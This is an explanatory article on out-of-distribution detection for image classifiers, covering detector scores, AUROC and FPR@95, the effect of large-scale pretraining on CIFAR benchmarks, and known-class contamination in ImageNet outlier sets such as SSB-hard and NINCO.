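# Near-Outlier and Adversarial Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection After Large-Scale Pretraining

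## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model belongs to any of the classes the model learned to recognise. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which always return one class from a fixed list. A system that will receive unfamiliar images therefore needs a separate check that can reject an image or hand it to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the name to 2017 and give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies.

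For example, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs, include zebra, gazelle and Arabian camel but not giraffe. When a classifier for these classes receives a photograph of a giraffe, it computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the thousand logits into probabilities that add up to one. No probability is left for "none of these", so the classifier might answer "gazelle", possibly with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

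An OOD detector computes a single number for each input, the detector score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, classify an input as in-distribution (ID) if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and as OOD otherwise. Developers typically choose $\lambda$ so that 95% of images from the known classes are classified as ID, which requires no examples of outliers.

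### What counts as an outlier

Some fields define out-of-distribution (OOD) data statistically. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on monitoring vision-based landing systems, describes it as anything not drawn from the training distribution. Under this definition, a photo of a zebra in thick fog could be OOD even if "zebra" is a training label. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) instead defines an input as OOD when its true label is outside the set of training labels, so the same photo would be in-distribution. SSB-hard and NINCO, two benchmarks of outliers for ImageNet classifiers, use the label-based definition.

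Large pretrained models make the statistical definition hard to apply. The vision-language model CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, and giraffes were surely among them. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the known classes by the classification task, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines an outlier for CLIP as an image that matches none of the class names the user supplies. If the user's list omits giraffes, a giraffe is an outlier even if CLIP saw giraffes during pretraining.

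The fog is an example of covariate shift, and the giraffe is an example of semantic shift. Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ its label. Covariate shift changes how known classes look. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Semantic shift changes what the images show, so $P(Y)$ changes and new classes appear. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift differently, as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ with $P(X)$ held fixed. That definition fits the giraffe badly, because images of a new animal also change $P(X)$. Yang and colleagues note that a shift in $P(Y)$ naturally causes one in $P(X)$.

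Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Some hold that a good model should cope with every change of appearance, and that detection should concern only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes make the classification task ill-posed even when the list of labels stays the same, so a safe system should catch them. "Full-spectrum" benchmarks, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes in its experiments, instead count altered images of known classes as ID and penalize a detector for rejecting them. The scheme of Yang and colleagues also treats adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that an attacker computes to move a score, as covariate shift. A giraffe photograph with such a perturbation combines both kinds of shift, because the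 class is new and an attacker has altered the pixels.

Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) call samples far-OOD when both their meaning and their style are very different from the training data, and near-OOD when their meaning is similar. For an ImageNet classifier, a giraffe is near-OOD and a close-up of a house number is far-OOD. The distinction is a matter of degree, and near-OOD samples are generally harder to detect.

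Anomaly detection and open-set recognition are closely related to OOD detection. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and doesn't need to sort it into classes. A typical use is finding defective products on an assembly line, where the defect is often a covariate shift. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the training data for anomaly detection may also contain some unnoticed anomalies. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes correctly and reject unknown ones, which is also the usual goal of OOD detection.

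The choice of test long separated open-set recognition from OOD detection. Open-set researchers divided the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers took their outliers from a different dataset. Wang, Vaze and Han ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that a method that does well on one is likely to do well on the other. As of June 2024, Miyai and colleagues had found no open-set papers using vision-language models at the leading conferences and journals, and they concluded that open-set recognition had merged into OOD detection with hard outliers.

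### Datasets and pretrained backbones

Much of the early work used two sets of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred, including flowers, fish, insects, trees and household devices. Both contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They share no classes, so each can supply outliers for the other, but some of their classes are similar. For example, "truck" in CIFAR-10 covers only large trucks, and CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) treats CIFAR-10 images as near-OOD for a CIFAR-100 model and street-view photographs of house numbers as far-OOD. Pretraining sharply raised scores on the near-OOD test.

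ImageNet is much larger, and its labels come from WordNet, a database of English words that groups synonyms into concepts and links each concept to a more general one. For example, a gazelle is an antelope, an antelope is a bovid, and a bovid is a ruminant; a giraffe is also a ruminant. Researchers can use these links to estimate roughly how closely an unknown class is related to the known ones. The full collection, ImageNet-21K, has about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 of these concepts. ImageNet-1K is a selection of 1,000 classes with about 1.3 million training images. The remaining concepts are a convenient source of outliers, and SSB-hard draws on them.

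ImageNet-21K, which includes giraffes, also serves as pretraining data. In pretraining, a network learns from a large general dataset before it is adapted to a specific task. The result is a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. A developer can then adapt the backbone by fine-tuning it or by adding a linear probe. Fine-tuning continues the training on the ID classes and adjusts the backbone's weights. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and read the features just before the final layer. A Vision Transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. A linear probe leaves the backbone frozen and trains only one new layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features.

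CLIP needs neither step. Its image encoder and text encoder map their inputs into the same feature space. Training on 400 million image-text pairs raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers the similarity between mismatched pairs. To build a classifier, the user writes a prompt for every class, such as "this is a photo of a gazelle", and encodes the prompts. The classifier then assigns each new image to the class whose encoded prompt is closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no training images for the task. The classifier still has to choose a class from the list even when none of them fits. In an example from Ming and colleagues, CLIP labels a tree as a bird.

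### Scores computed from logits

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) groups detector scores by whether they are computed from the network's softmax probabilities, logits, or features. Here, $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ out of $K$ classes, and a higher score always means "more likely ID".

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class:

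$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

It costs nothing to compute and works better than the noise example might suggest, because confidence on outliers tends to be lower than on known images even when it is high in absolute terms. With many similar classes it runs into trouble. A clear photograph of a dog may divide its probability among several breeds and end up with low confidence, although dogs are thoroughly familiar to the network. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit instead:

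$$S_{\text{max-logit}}(x)=\max_k f_k(x)$$

If two breeds both have a logit of 8 and a third class has 0, MSP is about 50%, but the maximum logit is still 8. On CIFAR-10, switching from MSP to the maximum logit barely changed the average AUROC (a measure of ranking quality, explained below), from 90.08% to 90.22%. On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%.

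The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, borrowed the quantity from physics, where low energy marks a likely state. With the sign reversed, so that known images score high, it is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=T\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose one image has the logits 8, 4 and 4, and another has 4, 0 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images have an MSP of 96.5%. Their energy scores are 8.04 and 4.04. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

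At $T=1$, the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both the maximum logit and the energy score tend to be higher for known images, so subtracting one from the other loses some of the signal that separates these images from outliers. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six outlier sets, replacing MSP with the energy score cut the average share of outliers accepted as known from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images.

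### Scores computed from features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_k$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features vary around their class means. For an image with features $z$,

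$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_k \,(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks distances along directions in which the class varies a great deal and stretches them where it varies little. In two dimensions, put the class centre at the origin and let the variances be 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second, with no correlation. The point (2, 2) then has a squared distance of $2^2/1 + 2^2/4 = 5$, and its score is −5. The two steps of length 2 count very differently: the first contributes 4 and the second only 1. (Fort and colleagues multiply the distance by one half, which leaves every ranking unchanged.)

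The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues motivate this by showing that a softmax classifier has the same mathematical form as a classifier derived from such clouds. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, and Sun and colleagues found that the features they examined failed a statistical test of normality. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced part of the problem to feature vectors whose lengths vary widely. Rescaling every vector to length one consistently improved Mahalanobis-based detection across 44 models.

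Near-OOD images expose another weakness. The distance is a sum over all directions in feature space, and in many directions outliers and known images look alike. Those directions add noise that can drown the few informative ones. Ren and colleagues correct for this with the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian, the background, to all the training features without regard to class, and subtract the distance to it:

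$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x)=-\min_k\left[\mathrm{MD}_k(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_k$ is the squared distance to class $k$ and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the squared distance to the background. In the example, let the background have the same centre as the class and a variance of 4 along both axes. The point (2, 2) then has a squared background distance of $4/4 + 4/4 = 2$, so its relative distance is 5 − 2 = 3 and its score is −3. All of this relative distance comes from the first axis. The second contributes 1 − 1 = 0 because the class varies as much along it as the whole dataset does, so it doesn't help separate the classes. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the correction raised AUROC from about 75% to 81% for a network without pretraining. It often helped little after fine-tuning a pretrained model, perhaps because fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative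 directions.

Sun and colleagues dispense with Gaussians. They scale all feature vectors to length one, $\hat z = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and measure the distance from the test image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x)=-\lVert \hat z-\hat z_{(k)}\rVert$$

The experiments used the 50th nearest neighbour for CIFAR-10 and the 200th for CIFAR-100. The method makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but it has to store features for the training set and search them for every new image.

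ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Wang, Li and colleagues first find the principal subspace, the set of directions along which the training features vary most. The part of an image's feature vector that falls outside it is the residual $r(x)$, which should be small for known images. They multiply the residual's length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that on the training images the result is on average as large as the top logit. The product becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class, "outlier", and the softmax probability of that class is the ViM score. With the sign reversed to make higher mean ID,

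$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=-\frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}}{e^{\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert}+\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

This ranks images in the same order as the energy score minus $\alpha\lVert r(x)\rVert$. To rank as in-distribution, an image therefore needs strong evidence for some known class and features that lie where training features normally lie. A giraffe image that produces a high gazelle logit may still have a large residual $r(x)$, which lowers its rank.

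CLIP calls for a different score, since its classes are pieces of text. Let $s_k(x)$ be the cosine similarity between the image's features and the prompt for class $k$; cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ming and colleagues define maximum concept matching (MCM) as

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

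with the temperature $\tau$ set to 1 by default. The formula looks like MSP, but softmax plays the opposite part. In an ordinary classifier it discards useful information about the size of the logits. In CLIP, outliers tend to have nearly equal similarity to all the class prompts, and softmax brings out the contrast with a known image, whose best match stands clear of the rest. Ming and colleagues prove that if the similarities are even enough and the temperature exceeds a certain bound, softmax lets through no more outliers than the raw maximum similarity does. The resulting numbers are useless as probabilities. With 1,000 classes, a best similarity of 0.30 and 0.20 for all the others, MCM is about 0.0011, against 0.0010 for an image equally similar to everything. Only the ordering matters.

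### Measuring a detector

The usual summary of that ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area as the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

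This makes it easy to compute by hand. Suppose four ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.3. That makes eight pairs of one ID image and one outlier. The outlier at 0.3 scores below all four ID images, which gives four correct pairs. The outlier at 0.7 scores below only two of them, which gives two more. Six of eight pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 75%. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

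FPR@95 is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. With only four ID images, the threshold must accept all of them, so it is 0.4. The outlier at 0.7 passes and the one at 0.3 does not, so FPR@95 is 50%.

AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no one would use, so it can disagree with FPR@95. When Liu and colleagues switched from MSP to energy with photographs of textures as outliers, FPR@95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. Neither measure depends on how rare outliers are, which matters a great deal in practice. If one image in a thousand shows an unknown class, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images raises about fifty false alarms for every outlier present. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended reporting the area under the precision-recall curve as well, because it does depend on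 how rare outliers are.

OOD researchers usually count ID images as the positives, so **a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepted as normal**. This is a missed detection, whereas in medicine or security a false positive is usually a needless alarm. The direction of the scores also varies between papers. Wang, Li and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues, define theirs so that higher means more anomalous. Reversing both the sign of the scores and the choice of positive class leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR@95 then measures the share of normal images rejected at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

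## What did pretraining achieve on the older benchmarks?

In 2020, the best detectors separated far-OOD images from known ones almost perfectly but did much worse on near-OOD images. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues compared methods on several pairs of datasets in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020). With CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as outliers, four methods exceeded 99% AUROC. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, MSP reached 77.1%, the Mahalanobis score 77.5% and their own method 78.3%.

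Winkens and colleagues also measured how near each outlier class was to the known classes. They trained five networks on all the classes of both datasets, with correct labels, and recorded how much probability the networks gave to the known classes when the input was an outlier. The logarithm of the average is the "confusion log probability". With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, it ranged from −4.5 to −2.6 across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is roughly 1% to 7% if the logarithm is natural. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, it ranged from −7.4 to −0.8, or from under 0.1% to about 45%, because some CIFAR-100 classes, such as oranges, are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, while others, such as pickup trucks, are very similar. CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 (the known dataset comes first) was therefore the purer near-OOD test, and also the harder one.

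The scores were plausibly low because a classifier needs only the features that distinguish its training classes. In a toy example from the same paper, two classes differ along one axis and the outliers differ from both along another. Ordinary training discards the second axis and gives an AUROC of 67%. Contrastive training, which pulls altered copies of one image together in feature space and pushes different images apart, keeps both axes and raises AUROC to 100%. On the real pair of datasets, contrastive training improved on the best earlier method by less than a point, perhaps because the network still learned only from CIFAR-100 images.

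By 2021 the best published result was about 85%. Fort and colleagues credit it to Hongjie Zhang and three co-authors, who in 2020 trained a classifier jointly with a second network that estimates how probable an image's features are.

### From 85% to 96%

Fort and colleagues used features learned outside the task, by pretraining on ImageNet-21K. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, their Vision Transformer reached 95.5% AUROC using the Mahalanobis score, and a variant that first passes the image through a convolutional network reached 96.2%. Even plain MSP reached 92%. With the datasets' roles reversed, the better of the two models reached 98.5%.

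In the same year, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) got nearly the same numbers in *OODformer*, with 96.1% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100. They also fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer and measured Mahalanobis distance, but used a separate covariance matrix for each class.

An AUROC of 96% still leaves a fair number of errors. When Fort and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 outliers, their best model also rejected 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images. With MSP, it rejected 37.7%.

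### Data, labels and architecture

Fort and colleagues repeated the experiment with other pretrained networks. Big Transfer (BiT) is a family of convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, as a Vision Transformer does, but relates them to one another through ordinary layers instead of attention. DINO is a way of pretraining a Vision Transformer without labels. All the results below are for CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning.

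| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M R50x1 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT-M R101x3 (larger) | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision Transformer with convolutional first stage | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
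| Vision Transformer, DINO pretraining | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

Pretraining on a large dataset was not enough by itself to beat the 85% record. The smaller BiT network was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and it scored 81.7%. Classification accuracy doesn't explain the differences between networks either. The larger BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the plain Vision Transformer but scored more than five points lower at out-of-distribution detection.

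Architecture seems to matter, though it's hard to say which part. Koner and colleagues attributed their result to attention, which lets a transformer combine evidence from the whole image. But attention can't be essential, because MLP-Mixer has none and came within a quarter of a point of the plain Vision Transformer. Convolution can't be the obstacle either, since the best model in the table has a convolutional first stage. The BiT networks also differ from the others in size and training procedure, and the comparison doesn't separate these factors.

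Using labels in pretraining improved detection. The DINO model, pretrained without labels, reached 88.8%, already above the old record. Fort and colleagues compared it with a label-pretrained model, whose fine-tuning they stopped early so that the two were about equally accurate. The label-pretrained model reached 93.1%. They attributed the gap of about four points to supervision, but this is a rough estimate because DINO also differs from ordinary supervised training in other ways.

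The table has no Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 alone, so we can't tell how much of the eleven-point gain over the old record came from pretraining and how much from the change of network. Koner and colleagues considered the two inseparable in practice and said most transformers require pretraining on large datasets.

The 2021 method also included fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, and of CIFAR-10 automobiles. The pretrained network separated the three groups even before fine-tuning, but the automobiles received clearly higher Mahalanobis distances only afterward. Without fine-tuning, CLIP reached just 69.5% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 when given only the hundred class names.

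### A rough human comparison

Fort and colleagues tested themselves to see how well a person would do. A program displayed twenty images at a time, drawn at random from the two datasets, and the person clicked on every image that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their average AUROC was 95.9% over three sessions in April 2021, with 3,780 images in all.

That is very close to the model's 96.2%, but the person had to remember ten classes, while the model had to know a hundred. A closer comparison is the model with CIFAR-10 as its known data, which reached 98.5%. However, the person could answer only yes or no, so the AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images left alone. A person who could grade each image by confidence might well have scored higher. The participants were also researchers who knew the datasets, and Fort and colleagues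 did not claim to have found the best possible human performance.

Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. The CIFAR-10 images that the model most confidently misclassified as in-distribution included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Many of the others were vehicles, since the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" and the CIFAR-100 class "bus" both include many vans. No detector can get such cases right except by luck or by learning the labellers' habits. However, the same model scored above 99% when given a few example outliers, so these cases don't limit performance to 96%.

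### A smaller step in genomics

Fort and colleagues tried the same idea on DNA. In a real bacterial sample, 60% to 80% of the sequences can come from classes that nobody has studied. The benchmark treats ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as known and sixty classes discovered after 2016 as outliers. Each input is a string of 250 DNA letters. The best earlier result, from a convolutional network, was 66% AUROC.

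The genomics transformer was pretrained to predict hidden letters, which made up 15% of each sequence, and then fine-tuned to classify the ten known classes. With the Mahalanobis score, it reached an AUROC of 77.5%. The gain in percentage points was as large as on CIFAR, but many more errors remained. The share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 34% to 23% in genomics, compared with 15% to 4% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown bacteria, the detector also rejected 68% of the known ones.

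The difference in pretraining data may explain part of this. The image models were pretrained on a huge general collection, while the DNA model was pretrained only on the task's own training sequences and the unlabelled validation set, which contains some other unknown bacteria. The genomics result therefore supports pretraining as a technique but provides little evidence about scale.

### Was near-OOD detection close to solved?

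Fort and colleagues wrote that their CIFAR results, including those with example outliers, were "essentially closing the gap" to ideal performance. A year later, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) called the most popular benchmarks saturated because of these results and warned that they could give a false impression of robustness.

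The CIFAR pair is a useful test because both datasets come from the same larger collection, Tiny Images, so a detector can't succeed merely by picking up differences in camera or image source. But it is a single pair, and its outliers belong to just ten classes of animals and vehicles. At 32 by 32 pixels, an image can hardly show the details that distinguish one species of bird from another. The network may also have already learned what the outlier classes look like during pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Finally, the outliers were all ordinary photographs, with no alterations meant to deceive the detector.

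To create harder test cases, Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like the known data but on which an ensemble of classifiers disagrees. They treated that disagreement as a sign that the picture shows no known class. The pretrained Vision Transformer did consistently worse on these images than on the standard tests. This evidence is suggestive at best, because classifiers can also disagree about a distorted picture of a known class. Models that did well on the generated images also tended to do well on the standard tests, so a saturated test can still rank models correctly even if it overstates how good they all are.

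### The CIFAR pair in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still routinely use the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 pair, partly because it is included in OpenOOD, a shared set of benchmarks and code. How much they learn from it depends on the network. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the current version, uses CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100. The standard network is a small ResNet-18 trained only on the known classes. MSP averages 80.3% on the two sets, while the Mahalanobis score, which did so well on pretrained transformers, averages only 58.7%. Keeping the network fixed lets researchers compare scores on equal terms, but because that network isn't pretrained, the results don't show the effect of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues consider larger datasets such as ImageNet more important.

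New methods are still tested in this setting. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses OpenOOD's own ResNet-18 networks, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes the CIFAR pairs alongside the ImageNet tests. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (November 2026), MSP gets 78.5% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, about the same as in 2020. A score that combines MSP with class centres beat MSP on all the other CIFAR tests but lost on this one. So for small networks, this pair still reveals weaknesses that don't show up in tests with easier outliers.

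Detectors built on CLIP haven't saturated the CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 benchmark either. Two recent ones compare each image with the class names and with many other texts meant to match outliers. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 84.2% on this pair and *TINS* (2026) reports 82.3%, both more than ten points below the fine-tuned transformers of 2021. *COOkeD* (2025), which also uses CLIP, keeps the pair but adds satellite images and textures to test outside what it calls CLIP's "comfort zone".

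With the strongest image backbones, matching the old record no longer requires fine-tuning or labels, although labels gave an advantage in 2021. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used DINOv3, a successor to DINO, without changing its weights. They trained a small additional model on the features of unlabelled CIFAR-100 images to judge how typical a new image's features are, and reached 94.3% against CIFAR-10. For the reverse pair, they also tried a simpler detector, a single Gaussian fitted to the features of all CIFAR-10 images, regardless of class. Its AUROC rose from 86.4% with the small version of DINOv3 to 92.3% with the medium one and 97.0% with the large one.

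Barkley and colleagues' two detectors had converged as the backbone grew. They worried that this might be an artefact of saturated benchmarks, so they added harder tests with 200 ImageNet classes as the known data. On these tests, the large backbone with the single Gaussian reached 90.8% on NINCO and 86.5% on SSB-hard.

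## How were the harder benchmarks built, and are their outliers really outliers?

NINCO and SSB-hard are among the benchmarks that use ImageNet-1K as the known data and test on outliers close to its thousand classes. An image is a valid outlier only if none of those classes appears anywhere in it. The classes include plates, poles and oranges as well as hundreds of animals, so ordinary photographs often contain at least one.

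### Choosing outliers by name or by confidence

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) to test whether a model notices new classes rather than changes in low-level image properties. They started with a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K that drops classes with few images and keeps about 11,000 classes. They set aside the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes and picked two groups of 1,000 from the rest, using distance in the WordNet tree to measure how close each class is in meaning to the known ones. SSB-hard contains close classes, and SSB-easy contains distant ones. Each set has about 50,000 images. The full suite also includes collections of birds, cars and aircraft, chosen because their classes have clear definitions.

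ImageNet-O (2021) contains 2,000 images, also taken from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K. They were chosen because a ResNet-50 trained on 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes gave them high confidence, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein explain in *In or Out?* (2023), so they are hard for that network, though not necessarily for another. If a picture of a known class slips past the class filter, it will probably pass the confidence filter too, because a classifier should be confident about known classes.

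Both methods assume that if an ImageNet-21K class is not on the ImageNet-1K list, its images show something outside ImageNet-1K. This assumption often fails because ImageNet-21K mixes general and specific concepts, so a class missing from the list may still be a subtype of an ImageNet-1K class or a broader category that includes one.

### Known classes among the outliers

To check how often this happens, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each commonly used outlier set, searched them by hand for ImageNet-1K classes, and left unclear cases out of the count. The table gives some of their results. Its last two columns show how an ideal detector would score on each set, calculated as explained below.

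| Outlier set | Images that show a known class | FPR@95 of an ideal detector | AUROC of an ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 71.5% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 73.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |

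With 400 images per set, the mid-range percentages are accurate to within about five points. That is precise enough to say that more than half of the images in Places and Species, two widely used sets, were ones a good detector should accept.

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the supposed outlier class overlaps with a known class. "Hayfield" in Places overlaps with ImageNet-1K's class for hay, "rainbow lorikeet" in SSB overlaps with "lorikeet", and "pickle" and "analytical balance" in ImageNet-O overlap with "cucumber" and "scale". WordNet doesn't reveal all of these cases. It lists "police dog" as neither a parent nor a child of any other dog class, but most photographs of police dogs show German shepherds, which are a known class.

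In incidental contamination, the outlier class is valid but the photograph also contains an object from a known class. A picture of a table knife may include a plate, one of the sky may include a plane, and the stripes in the "striped" category of Textures often belong to a zebra. This may be why SSB-easy turned out more contaminated than SSB-hard, since the distance between two class names in WordNet does little to predict what else is in a picture.

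Dropping the contaminated classes removes categorical contamination, but removing incidental contamination requires someone to look at every image. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that software can't easily do this, since a program that could find every known object in a set of difficult outliers would already have solved the problem the benchmark is meant to pose.

### What contamination does to the scores

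Let $c$ be the share of the outlier set that really shows known classes. Let $a$ be the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $b$ the share of true outliers that it accepts. The measured error is then

$$\text{FPR@95}=c\,a+(1-c)\,b$$

An ideal detector rejects every true outlier, so $b=0$. If the contaminating images look like any other images of known classes, it accepts 95% of them, so $a=0.95$. On SSB-hard, this gives 0.416 × 0.95 = 0.395. **A detector that makes no mistakes on true outliers would appear to let 39.5% of them through.**

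AUROC has a similar ceiling. The ideal detector ranks every true outlier below a random ID image, but does so for a contaminating image only half the time. Its AUROC on SSB-hard is therefore 58.4% + 41.6% × 0.5 = 79.2%.

Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a strong model recognises most of the known objects in SSB-hard and accepts 90% of the contaminating images, but only 20% of the true outliers. Its measured FPR@95 is 0.416 × 0.90 + 0.584 × 0.20 = 49.1%. A weak model that accepts 40% of both kinds scores 40.0%. The weak model looks better, although it accepts twice as many true outliers.

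Bitterwolf and colleagues show real images where this happens. In a picture of an empty desert road with a pole beside it, a Vision Transformer recognised the pole, which is a known class, and accepted the image with high confidence. The benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 didn't recognise anything, had low confidence, and so got credit for rejecting the image. In a picture of a flying fox with oranges in the background, the Vision Transformer recognised the oranges. The ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was below the threshold, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly rejected.

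Whether the flying fox photograph counts as an outlier depends on the definition. The animal is its subject and belongs to no known class, so someone who wanted an alert whenever a new animal appeared would agree with the ResNet-50's rejection. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image an outlier only if it contains no known class, even in the background, and they argue that evaluations of image classifiers already rely on this assumption.

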